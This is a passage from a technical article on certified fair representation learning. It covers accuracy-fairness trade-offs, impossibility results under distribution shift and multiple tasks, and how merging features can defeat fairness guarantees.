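| 2,000 people, each value split into ten, optimal adversary | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 2,000 people, adversary with a balanced accuracy of 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

FRG's bound is much tighter than FARE's in the first three rows. In the last row, the adversary is weak and FRG's bound is less than half the true worst case. The weak adversary does not affect FARE's certificate.

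Luo and colleagues report that FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the desired ε, and that the same certificate often served for several values of ε. FRG also tended to give a higher AUC, especially at small ε. These results favor FRG for an owner who needs a specific limit. But FARE's certificate, unlike FRG's ε, holds without any assumptions about the vendor's model. In these experiments, FARE's representations also usually stayed within the desired limits, even though its certificates didn't guarantee this.

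The 2023 version by Luo and colleagues was closer to FARE in this respect, because it bounded the information in Z instead of testing an adversary. However, this approach left their Adult representation poor for prediction.

### Tests and certificates in 2026

Newer methods for hiding a sensitive attribute still often rely on trained classifiers to check the result. *MUtE* (2026), for example, trains small neural networks for at most 20 passes through the data and averages their accuracy and fairness over five runs. This estimates how much a typical vendor training similar networks could recover. However, the average includes no margin for sampling error, and short training may miss information.

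FRG's test could supply the missing margin because it is valid for any frozen encoder. FRG belongs to a family called Seldonian algorithms. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) states that these algorithms can certify the solutions they return but can't regulate a solution that a third party trained. FRG's test can at least accept or reject a third party's encoder, although it can't repair one that fails.

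*KINDER* (2026) is a natural candidate. It passes Z through a fixed set of random nonlinear functions, then projects out the directions that carry the sensitive attribute A. After estimating the projection, the owner can encode new people without knowing their groups, whereas FRG's encoder takes A as an input. Like the earlier kernel methods, KINDER may not stop a vendor who uses a different nonlinear model, so the owner would want to include such models among the adversaries in the test.

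An owner who can make the predictions themselves has a simpler option. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) trains a classifier by minimising an objective that includes a bound on the classifier's unfairness, measured by demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity. The bound needs no optimal adversary because it applies only to this classifier, so it doesn't cover one that a vendor trains after receiving the data.

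## What the guarantee costs in accuracy

If two groups differ in the outcome that a vendor predicts, limiting the vendor's unfairness also limits its accuracy. The vendor loses some accuracy because its own classifier has to be fair, and it can lose more because every other classifier on Z has to be fair too.

### A lower bound from base rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a minimum for the first of these losses. Let p₀ and p₁ be the groups' base rates, meaning the shares of their members with Y = 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be their rates of positive predictions. If 30% of a group has Y = 1 and a classifier predicts 1 for 45% of it, at least 15% of the predictions are wrong. Each group's error rate, e₀ or e₁, is therefore at least the difference between its base rate and its rate of positive predictions. By the triangle inequality,

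|p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − r₀| + |r₀ − r₁| + |r₁ − p₁| ≤ e₀ + |r₀ − r₁| + e₁

The middle term is the demographic parity distance, so

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − demographic parity distance

McNamara and colleagues report that 30.8% of men and 11.1% of women in the Adult data have high incomes. Under exact parity, the error rates for men and women must sum to at least 0.197, so the classifier is wrong about at least 9.8% of one sex. If an owner guarantees that unfairness will be no more than 0.1, the sum is at least 0.097 for every vendor that predicts income.

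Some classifiers reach the bound exactly. In the earlier lender example, the base rates were 0.6 and 0.3. The rule that approved 45 people per group refused 15 repayers in group 0 and approved 15 defaulters in group 1. Its error rate was 0.15 in each group, so the two rates sum to 0.30, which equals the difference between the base rates.

The overall error rate can be much lower than this sum if one group is small. Suppose a classifier has access to everyone's true income and reaches parity on Adult by predicting a high income for the 30.8% of men who have one and for 30.8% of women. All of its errors are on women, but its overall error rate is only 6.5% because women make up a third of the dataset.

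### Why equalized odds escapes the bound

A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds even when base rates differ. The earlier formula for the demographic parity distance under equalized odds, |t − u| × |p₀ − p₁|, turns the bound into

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| × (1 − |t − u|)

For a perfect classifier, the true positive rate t is 1 and the false positive rate u is 0, so the right-hand side is 0. A representation can avoid this constraint in the same way. If Z equals Y, every classifier on Z treats people with the same outcome identically, regardless of group.

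This requires an owner who can predict Y perfectly. With imperfect predictions, equalized odds usually lowers accuracy, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where it fell by 1.5 percentage points. Approved applicants can also repay at different rates in each group. Suppose the lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group. In group 0 it approves 48 repayers and 8 defaulters, so 86% of those approved repay. In group 1 it approves 24 repayers and 14 defaulters, so only 63% repay. Zhao and Gordon cite a theorem by Alexandra Chouldechova that when base rates differ, no imperfect yes-or-no classifier can equalise both the error rates and these repayment rates.

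### How much accuracy vendors lose in practice

Real classifiers make many mistakes even without a fairness constraint, so the parity bound is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost by adding one. Zhao and Gordon trained a network to predict income on the Adult dataset, with an adversary attached to its last hidden layer. The last column of the table gives their bound for each measured distance.

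| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Demographic parity distance | Sum of the groups' error rates | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.190 | 0.278 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

With a weight of 5, the distance fell by 83% and overall error rose by less than one percentage point. The lower bound rose by 0.157, but the actual sum rose by only 0.020 because it was already well above the bound. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and improved fairness almost not at all. For comparison, predicting a low income for everyone would give an error of about 25%. These distances describe one classifier trained together with the adversary, so a guarantee against every vendor could reduce accuracy more.

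Zhao and Gordon also prove that hiding group membership can bring the groups' error rates closer together if outcomes are predictable and the best rule is similar for both groups. On Adult, the difference between the two error rates fell only from 0.115 to 0.106 at a weight of 5.

The first steps towards parity are cheap because some people are nearly impossible to classify anyway. If someone has a 50% chance of a high income, either prediction is equally likely to be wrong, so a classifier can switch its prediction for free. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use earlier results on the most accurate classifier at each level of unfairness. For demographic parity, it predicts 1 when a person's chance of Y = 1 reaches

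½ + λ / (2 × group's share of the population), in the favoured group

½ − λ / (2 × group's share of the population), in the other group

A larger λ gives a smaller gap. On Adult, λ = 0.1 puts the cut-off at about 0.57 for men and 0.35 for women. The women's cut-off moves twice as far from 0.5 because there are half as many women, so each switched prediction changes their rate twice as much. As λ grows, the classifier has to switch predictions that were more likely to be right, so each further reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by more.

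Sharma and colleagues estimate this best possible trade-off from people's groups and their chances of Y = 1, without using their features. On Adult, they estimated these chances with a logistic regression. At a given level of unfairness, the estimated minimum error was lower than that of every rival method they compared, which suggests that better methods could avoid some of the accuracy loss. However, if the logistic regression was overconfident, the estimated minimum is too low.

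*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) also computes the best trade-off on Adult and finds that it clearly beats the one reached by PF-SMG, a training method by Liu and Vicente. PF-SMG was less accurate even at its most accurate setting, so part of its loss is unrelated to fairness. Limited data also causes a loss. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) bound how far a designer with a finite sample can fall short of the best trade-off when one model serves every group. The shortfall affects the groups unequally, so the number of people sampled from each group matters.

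### The extra cost of making every classifier fair

All of these measurements concern a single classifier. In *Incentives Needed for Low-Cost Fair Lateral Data Reuse*, Maio and Chaintreau (2020) distinguish the accuracy lost by requiring fairness from the accuracy lost by hiding group membership. They use a four-person example to show that hiding group membership can reduce accuracy even when requiring fairness does not.

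| Person | Group | Label for vendor 1 | Label for vendor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dan | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Half of each group has label 1 in both tasks, so perfect predictions satisfy parity. With the original records, the vendors could get all eight labels right, but an adversarial vendor could also use those records to approve group 0 and refuse group 1. To prevent this, the owner has to assign each value of Z to the same number of records from each group.

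If the owner pairs Ann with Cat and Bob with Dan, vendor 1 still gets everything right. Vendor 2 makes one mistake per pair, because it has to give the same prediction to two people with different labels. If the owner instead pairs Ann with Dan and Bob with Cat, vendor 2 gets everything right and vendor 1 makes the mistakes. Either way, the vendors together get six labels right instead of eight, and choosing the pairs at random does not improve the total.

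The cost of hiding group membership can grow quickly with the number of tasks. Maio and Chaintreau study a model with two equal groups and random, independent labels. For a fixed population, the expected cost of fairness grows in proportion to the number of tasks n, while the cost of hiding membership grows at least as fast as 2^(n/2), as long as n is below about the base-2 logarithm of the population size. The cost of hiding membership grows this fast because n yes-or-no tasks sort people into 2ⁿ patterns of labels, and the owner can match people across groups without loss only if they share a pattern. Real labels are often correlated, which leaves fewer common patterns and probably slows the growth.

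Maio and Chaintreau propose protecting only against indifferent vendors. The owner releases data in which most records stay distinct and a few pairs are merged. If too many members of group 0 have label 1, the owner merges one of them with a member of group 1 who has label 0. The vendor has to treat both alike, which narrows the gap by one person. In their model, with about a million people and five tasks, there is at least a 70% chance that some such release lets every vendor do as well as its best fair classifier. But the owner needs every vendor's labels, and an adversarial vendor or a vendor with a new task could still discriminate.

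### The cost of mistrust

McNamara and colleagues measure the extra cost by comparing a vendor that sees only Z with a trusted party that has the original data. They score a classifier by

R = R_Y − λ × R_A

R_Y is the weighted rate of errors in predicting Y. R_A is the weighted rate of errors if someone reads the same decisions as guesses of A, so a higher R_A means that the decisions favour group 1 less. The weight λ sets how much this matters. Then

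cost of mistrust = (lowest R of any classifier on Z) − (lowest R of any classifier on X)

The guarantee lowers accuracy if the encoder merges people whom the trusted party would have treated differently, as with vendor 2 above. Otherwise, accuracy is unchanged.

For encoders whose output has the same form as the original record, they prove that

cost of mistrust ≤ (l_Y + λ × l_A) × average distance between X and f(X)

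Here l_Y is the most that a person's chance of Y = 1 can change per unit of distance between records, and l_A is the corresponding limit for the chance of belonging to group 1. An owner can measure the average distance without any labels. However, l_Y depends on the vendor's task, so an owner who does not know the task has to assume a value for l_Y.

McNamara and colleagues estimated the loss of accuracy on the Adult dataset and ProPublica's records of 7,214 criminal offences in Broward County, Florida. The ProPublica task was to predict reoffending within two years, and the sensitive attribute was whether the person was African-American. The recorded reoffending rates were 58.7% for African-Americans and 43.9% for others, so exact parity would force the two groups' error rates to sum to at least 0.148.

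McNamara and colleagues trained encoders without the outcome labels and gradually increased the weight on fairness. On both datasets, the estimated worst-case unfairness fell and the cost of mistrust rose, but errors in predicting Y rose only slightly, especially on Adult. They suggest that features unrelated to the sensitive attribute still predicted the outcome well. The cost of mistrust can rise without a large increase in error because it also counts the lost opportunity to trade accuracy for fairness. That opportunity matters to a fairness-driven vendor but not to an indifferent one, which cares only about R_Y.

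*Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness* (McNamara, 2019) reports the average distance between X and f(X) on these datasets instead of the cost itself. This distance also rose with the weight on fairness, but it is only used in an upper bound on the cost, so the rise does not show that vendors lost accuracy.

### A guarantee at no extra cost for one known task

An owner who knows the task can remove the extra cost completely. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, do this with a randomised encoder. Scaled up to 800 loan applicants, their example looks like this:

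| Group | Steady income? | Repayers | Defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 300 | 100 |
| 1 | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | No | 0 | 200 |

Without a fairness constraint, the best lender makes 200 mistakes. Under exact parity, a lender that never randomises has to approve everyone or nobody, because all of group 0 looks the same. Either way, it makes 400 mistakes. But if the lender approves a random half of group 0 and everyone in group 1 with a steady income, it approves 50% of each group and makes 300 mistakes.

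The owner can build this rule into the data by giving one value of Z to a random half of group 0 and to the people in group 1 with a steady income, and a second value to everyone else. Each value covers half of each group, so no vendor can create a gap between the groups. Of the people with the first value, 62.5% repay, compared with 37.5% of those with the second. A vendor that maximises accuracy therefore approves the people with the first value and makes the same 300 mistakes as the best fair lender.

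In general, the owner ranks the people within each group by their chance of having Y = 1 and cuts both rankings into slices at the same percentiles, splitting ties at random if needed. The vendor sees only each person's slice. Agarwal and Deshpande prove that the best classifier on these slices is as accurate as the best fair classifier on the original data. They prove similar results for equal opportunity and equal false positive rates.

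The proofs assume that the owner knows the true distribution, and Agarwal and Deshpande ran no experiments. If the owner uses estimated chances, the groups may still be unevenly spread across the slices when new people are encoded. A certificate like FARE's could bound this error, since Z has a finite number of values. Because the encoding is random, two people in the same group with identical records can also get different decisions. The same can happen to one person who applies twice, unless the owner stores the first draw.

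Maio and Chaintreau point out an even simpler way to serve one vendor. The owner can work out the best fair decision for each person and release only that. The vendor then loses no accuracy beyond what fairness itself requires. But the owner has done the vendor's job, and a one-bit decision is of little use to vendors with other tasks, as in the extreme case that Pouget and colleagues describe.

Maio and Chaintreau's example of college admissions is a little more flexible. The owner replaces each applicant's score with their percentile within their own group. A college can then choose a cut-off to admit any share of applicants, and it will admit the same share of each group, taking the highest scorers. Colleges that admit different shares could use the same data, but only if they agree on the score.

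### Whether parity is worth its cost

Lechner and colleagues argue that fairness should usually take true outcomes into account. In their view, a university can fairly consider how likely a student is to succeed, and a court that convicts every criminal and nobody else is fair. Under parity, that court would be unfair if crime rates differed between the groups.

Requiring equal rates can also give a benefit to the wrong people. Suppose a disease affects 200 of 1,000 people in one group and 100 of 1,000 in another, and a clinic has a perfect test and 300 treatments. If it has to treat 150 people from each group, 50 sick people go untreated and 50 healthy people are treated. Equal opportunity would let the clinic treat everyone who is sick.

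McNamara gives two reasons why true outcomes may be the wrong standard. The first, mentioned earlier, is that historical decisions may be biased. Suppose 45 of 100 workers in each group do good work, but biased managers give good ratings to 60 in group 0 and 30 in group 1. A classifier that picks exactly the 45 good workers in each group satisfies parity and correctly identifies who does good work. Measured against the ratings, its error rates in the two groups sum to at least 0.30, but these errors are only disagreements with the managers.

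McNamara's second reason applies even when the labels are accurate. A group may reoffend more often because of long-term structural disadvantage. Decisions that achieve parity only among people with the same outcome could then reinforce that disadvantage, for example by justifying a higher incarceration rate for the group. Parity would still make predictions less accurate, but on this argument accuracy should not settle the matter. The argument does not show that parity is the right remedy, since a court that equalised detention rates might have to release people who are likely to reoffend or detain others who are not.

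The case for giving up accuracy is therefore strong when the owner has good reason to distrust the labels, as with the managers' ratings, and weak when the labels accurately record a need, as in the clinic. But an owner who releases one representation for unknown tasks can't tell which case applies, and a worst-case parity guarantee restricts the clinic as much as the employer.

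## New populations, new labels and added data

A certificate describes the population the data owner sampled, but a vendor may use the representation on other people, to predict another label, or together with its own data. Lechner and colleagues studied what a representation can guarantee in these cases and call the search for one that is fair for every task "basically a futile effort". *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2022), the published version, states more mildly that "in most cases, such goals are inaccessible".

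### Every classifier is unfair on some population

Lechner and colleagues prove that, however people are divided into two groups, any classifier that approves some people and refuses others is almost maximally unfair by demographic parity on some population.

The proof needs only one approved person and one refused person from different groups. If the classifier makes the same decision about everyone in one group, it must make the opposite decision about somebody in the other, because it doesn't treat everybody alike. If it makes both decisions in both groups, any approved member of group 0 can be paired with any refused member of group 1. In a population where half the people are copies of the approved person and half are copies of the refused one, the classifier approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so its demographic parity distance is 1.

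If an encoder assigns Z by a fixed rule and doesn't give everyone the same value, a classifier can separate the groups completely in some new population. For example, FARE's six-cell census tree had one cell for certain graduates over 24. Suppose a job site attracts only people in this cell from group 0 and only people outside it from group 1. A vendor that approves only people in the cell would then approve everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1, whatever certificate FARE gave for the census population.

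Adding noise to Z weakens this result but doesn't solve the owner's problem. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and two people from different groups have encodings a distance d apart before the noise is added. On a population made of copies of these two people, worst-case unfairness is 2Φ(d / 2σ) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. To keep this below 0.1 for every population, the owner has to place the encodings of any two people from different groups within about 0.25σ of each other. Any vendor's approval rates for two such people could then differ by at most 10 percentage points, so the data would be almost useless for prediction.

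Lechner and Ben-David concede that such an extreme set of applicants may be unlikely in practice. But they argue that any change in who applies is likely to affect fairness, though how much depends on the kind of change.

### A change in group sizes

Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank. The owner's training set has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a local branch receives 80 applications from the first group and 37 from the second. They argue that 80/37 is the ratio that matters for fairness, and that the owner could not have known it.

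This example doesn't work, even by the paper's own definition of demographic parity. The distance is the difference between the groups' approval rates, so group sizes don't affect it. A classifier that approves 30% of each group approves 3,000 and 6,000 people in the training set, and about 24 and 11 at the branch, but the distance is 0 in both cases. Worst-case unfairness doesn't change either, because total variation distance depends only on how Z is distributed within each group.

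Other work treats a change in group proportions as harmless to fairness measures. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) defines disparity so that relative group size has no effect on it. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) uses the term "subpopulation shift" for a change in group proportions alone, with the distribution of features and outcomes within each group unchanged. Under that assumption, the worst-case bounds for demographic parity and equalized odds stay the same.

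The branch's small size matters more than its ratio. If each applicant has a 30% chance of approval, the gap between the two groups' approval rates has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points at the branch and 0.6 points in the training set. Lechner and Ben-David suggest that one can treat the actual set of applicants as the population. By that standard, a perfectly fair representation will often look unfair at a small branch because of chance variation, which would also affect a lender that approved applicants at random.

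### A change in who applies

The claim therefore requires a change within a group. Suppose a new branch in the three-value example attracts a slightly different mix of people. The probabilities change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in group 0, and from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in group 1. Worst-case unfairness rises from 0.30 to 0.50, which exceeds the certificate of 0.45 that FARE gave with 1,000 people in each sample.

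By the triangle inequality,

new worst-case unfairness ≤ old worst-case unfairness + s₀ + s₁

where s₀ and s₁ are the total variation distances between the old and new distributions of Z in each group. Both are 0.1 here, so the limit is 0.50, which the new branch reaches exactly. An owner could add such a margin to a certificate, but only after deciding how far a vendor's population may differ from their own.

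Chen and colleagues derive similar margins for a single classifier. One applies when the outcome becomes more or less common but the distribution of features among people with each outcome stays the same. If the share of people with Y = 1 changes by at most B in each group, the demographic parity distance grows by at most B × |true positive rate − false positive rate|, summed over the two groups.

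The lender in the earlier table approves 80% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in group 0, and 70% and 20% in group 1. Suppose the share of repayers rises from 60% to 70% in group 0 and falls from 30% to 20% in group 1. The distance then grows from 0.17 to 0.29, an increase of 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.12. A more accurate lender would have a larger difference between its true and false positive rates, so the same change could increase the distance more.

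Chen and colleagues compared their margins with about 1.6 million US census records from 2014 to 2018, using income above $50,000 as the outcome and sex as the sensitive attribute. Within states, the income label changed most over those years, and the margin was larger than the real growth in the distance but of the same order of magnitude. Between states, the features differed more than the label, and the margin for this case was useful only for some of the cut-offs they tried.

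Features unrelated to the task can also make a classifier less fair on a new population. An and colleagues discuss one such feature, imaging equipment that differs between hospitals. Suppose a classifier has an equalized odds distance of 0 on images from one type of scanner and 0.4 on images from another, always to the same group's disadvantage. If 10% of the owner's images come from the second type, the overall distance is 0.04. At a hospital where 90% do, it is 0.36.

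An and colleagues prove that equalized odds carries over if the classifier satisfies it separately for each type of scanner. This also requires the new hospital to use the scanners in the same proportions for both groups. If it images group 0 mostly with one type and group 1 mostly with the other, the groups' error rates can differ again. And if the new hospital has a scanner that never appeared in the training data, the owner can't check whether the classifier satisfies equalized odds on it. For that case, An and colleagues extend LAFTR with a method that also trains on unlabelled data from the new population, so an owner who doesn't know where the data will go can't use it. The method rewards predictions that stay the same when an image is altered, and gives more weight to the groups where the model does worse.

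### When an outcome becomes more or less common

A demographic parity bound doesn't involve labels, so Luo and colleagues conclude that FRG's guarantee can hold under "label shift and concept drift". They leave changes in people's features or groups to future work. Their conclusion is correct if the labels change while the people stay the same. For example, a bank that stops counting late payers as repayers changes Y for some customers without changing anyone's Z.

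But label shift usually means the kind of change in outcome rates that Chen and colleagues' margin covers. If a group has fewer repayers, fewer of its members look like repayers, so the distribution of Z changes too, and FRG's guarantee doesn't cover that change. Suppose Z is "high" for 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, and half of each group repays. Half of each group then has a high Z, and worst-case unfairness is 0. If group 1's repayment rate falls to 20%, only 32% of the group has a high Z, and worst-case unfairness rises to 0.18.

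In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) proved the general result and measured the effect. They trained encoders on data in which the outcome was equally common in both groups, then tested them on data with 75% of one group's positive examples removed.

| What the encoder was trained to hide | Measure | Before the change | After the change |
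|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership overall | Demographic parity gap | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Group membership among people with the same outcome | Demographic parity gap | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Group membership among people with the same outcome | Equalized odds gap | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Equalized odds still held because removing some repayers at random doesn't change what the remaining repayers look like. Hiding group membership among people with the same outcome requires the vendor's labels, which gives a data owner a reason to prefer hiding it overall, though Parikh and colleagues see none.

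Equalized odds is also no safer against other changes, since Lechner and colleagues prove a counterpart of their first claim for it. Suppose a vendor approves some repayers and refuses others. In a new population, all the repayers in one group could be of the kind the vendor approves, and all those in the other group of the kind it refuses. The gap in false negative rates between the groups would then be 1.

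### Guarantees for a known population

Lechner and colleagues accept that demographic parity is achievable when the owner has access to the population on which fairness will be measured. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (2023) makes the same point in reply to them. Their claim rules out a guarantee for all tasks at once, but not a guarantee for a specific task.

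How often an owner knows the population remains in dispute. Lechner and colleagues think this is rare, because applicants differ between universities, programmes and years, and between bank branches and loan sizes. Their objection is strong against selling one encoded file to any buyer, but much weaker against a credit bureau that encodes applications for one bank, since the bureau can sample that bank's applicants and recompute the certificate as the applicant pool changes. Lechner and Ben-David ask anyone making claims about fair representations to specify the tasks and distributions those claims cover, which the bureau could do.

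*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) considers models judged by their predictive performance. If the training and test populations are identical, a representation can't remove group information that an ordinary model would encode without losing something relevant to predicting Y. Hiding group membership can therefore improve predictions only if the population changes, but an owner who promises parity needs it to stay the same.

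### Two tasks under equalized odds

A new label causes problems for equalized odds even if the population is the same. Suppose one vendor predicts whether people will repay a loan and another predicts whether they own a car. Lechner and colleagues prove that, unless each outcome is equally common in both groups, no representation can allow perfect predictions of both outcomes and guarantee equalized odds on both for every classifier.

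If Z allows perfect predictions of both outcomes, a vendor can use the perfect predictor of one as a classifier for the other. Each outcome must therefore satisfy equalized odds as a prediction of the other. The table shows two groups of 100 people for whom only one of the outcomes does.

| | Repays, owns a car | Repays, no car | Defaults, owns a car | Defaults, no car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 48 | 12 | 8 | 32 |
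| Group 1 | 24 | 6 | 14 | 56 |

In both groups, 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters own a car. A lender that approves car owners therefore has an equalized odds distance of 0 for repayment. But among car owners, 86% of group 0 and 63% of group 1 repay, and among people without a car, 27% and 10% do. If a vendor predicts that repayers own a car and defaulters don't, its equalized odds distance for car ownership is about 0.40.

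The general proof compares the sizes of the table's four cells. Equalized odds for repayment requires the two groups to have the same ratio of owners to non-owners among repayers, and also among defaulters. Equalized odds for car ownership requires them to have the same ratio of repayers to defaulters among owners, and also among non-owners. Together, these ratios determine what share of a group falls in each cell, so the shares must be the same in both groups. The groups therefore have equal repayment rates and equal ownership rates. Lechner and Ben-David note that the result also follows from an earlier theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues on conflicts between fairness criteria.

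Equal rates are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose half of each group repays and half owns a car, but the car owners are the people who repay in group 0 and the people who default in group 1. If a representation reveals both outcomes, a vendor can use it to predict that only car owners repay, which is right for everyone in group 0 and wrong for everyone in group 1.

The 2021 version of the lemma omits an exception. Suppose the second vendor predicts default instead of car ownership, so that its label is always the opposite of the first vendor's (g = 1 − f). Two of the four cells are empty, and no ratio links the two that remain. If Z records only whether a person repays, both vendors can predict perfectly. Every classifier on Z treats all repayers alike and all defaulters alike, so it satisfies equalized odds for both labels, even if 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 repay. The 2021 proof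 includes the claim that cases with empty cells are analogous to the main one, which is false for this case.

Lechner and Ben-David corrected this in 2022 by excluding labels that are exact opposites. The correction changes very little, because predicting default is the same task as predicting repayment with the answers reversed. The theorem has a more important limit, which is that it covers only perfect accuracy and exact fairness. Lechner and Ben-David do not establish how much accuracy and fairness an owner can have at once.

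### Approximate fairness on several criteria

Shen and colleagues studied that question at the same time, for a population that doesn't change. They describe a representation Z by two numbers. The first, α, is its worst-case unfairness, measured by demographic parity, and the second, β, is twice the lowest balanced error rate at predicting Y from Z, so β is 0 if Z allows perfect predictions.

They use α, β, the groups' sizes and their base rates to calculate limits on seven measures of unfairness. These are the demographic parity distance, the gaps in true positive and false positive rates, the average of those two gaps, and three measures of calibration. The calibration measures compare how often members of each group both receive a given score and have a given outcome.

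To find the limits for error rates, Shen and colleagues prove that a representation with only three yes-or-no features can reproduce the worst case. The features record the vendor's decision, the group in which a value of Z is more common, and the outcome with which it is more common. The eight combinations of these features and four of group and outcome give 32 unknown probabilities. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then gives the largest gap compatible with α and β. The calibration measures need a fourth feature and 64 unknowns.

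Each of the seven measures is at most C × max(α, β), where C depends on the measure, the base rates and the group sizes, so an owner who reduces both α and β lowers all seven limits. But α and β can't both be 0 if base rates differ. Shen and colleagues prove that β has a minimum, which equals the squared correlation between A and Y when α = 0.

For the lender's 200 applicants, this minimum is 0.09, but the actual conflict is stronger. Under exact parity, the rule with the best balanced accuracy approves 60 people in each group. These 120 people include 30 of the 110 defaulters, so β = 0.27.

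Calibration has the same limitation. Lechner and colleagues consider predictive rate parity, which requires people who receive the same decision to have the same chance of repaying, whatever their group. No representation can guarantee this for every classifier if base rates differ, because a vendor can always approve everyone. The repayment rates among approved applicants then equal the base rates, which are 60% and 30% in the lender's case. For a similar reason, Shen and colleagues' calibration measures can't fall below half the difference in base rates.

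Shen and colleagues present their work as a complement to the impossibility results, since it shows what can be achieved when the population does not change. This description is fair, though the limits can be very loose, as they were on the Adult dataset.

### Data the vendor already has

A vendor can also defeat a guarantee without new people or new labels, by adding a feature. Let Z be a random bit that is 1 for half of each group, and let the vendor's feature be W = Z XOR A, which is 0 if Z and A are equal and 1 if they differ.

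| A | Z | W | Do Z and W match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

Within each group, the two rows are equally likely. Z and W are each 1 for half of each group, so neither alone reveals anything about group membership. But a vendor that approves people whose Z and W match approves everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1. Lechner and colleagues use an eight-person example with the same pattern to prove that two features can each have a worst-case unfairness of 0 but together reach the maximum.

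Exact cases like this are unlikely in real data, but a weaker version only requires two features to be correlated differently in each group. Suppose half of each group works part-time and half owns a home. In group 0, 70% of people do both or neither, and in group 1, 40% do. Neither feature alone predicts group membership, but a vendor that approves only these people creates a gap of 0.3 in approval rates.

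Two owners' datasets can each have a valid certificate of almost 0 and still separate the groups completely once a vendor merges them. The same can happen when a single owner sells different encodings of the same people to vendors who later pool their data. To rule this out, the owner has to certify everything they have released about those people as one representation.

Merging is also easy for the vendors the scheme is meant to serve. A vendor with its own labels has to match them to the owner's records. Shen and colleagues give the example of linking browsing data to loan-loss records by name, email address or social security number. The vendor can use the same identifiers to attach any other feature it holds, possibly including the sensitive attribute.

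An owner who knows W can still make a narrower promise, that releasing Z won't let the vendor discriminate more than it already could with W alone. This holds if Z has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same W, because the total variation distance between the groups is then the same for Z and W together as for W alone. To train such an encoder, the owner needs the vendor's data, which a bank may not want to share. Removing names and other identifiers from the released records would make them harder to merge with W, but it would also stop the vendor from attaching its own labels.
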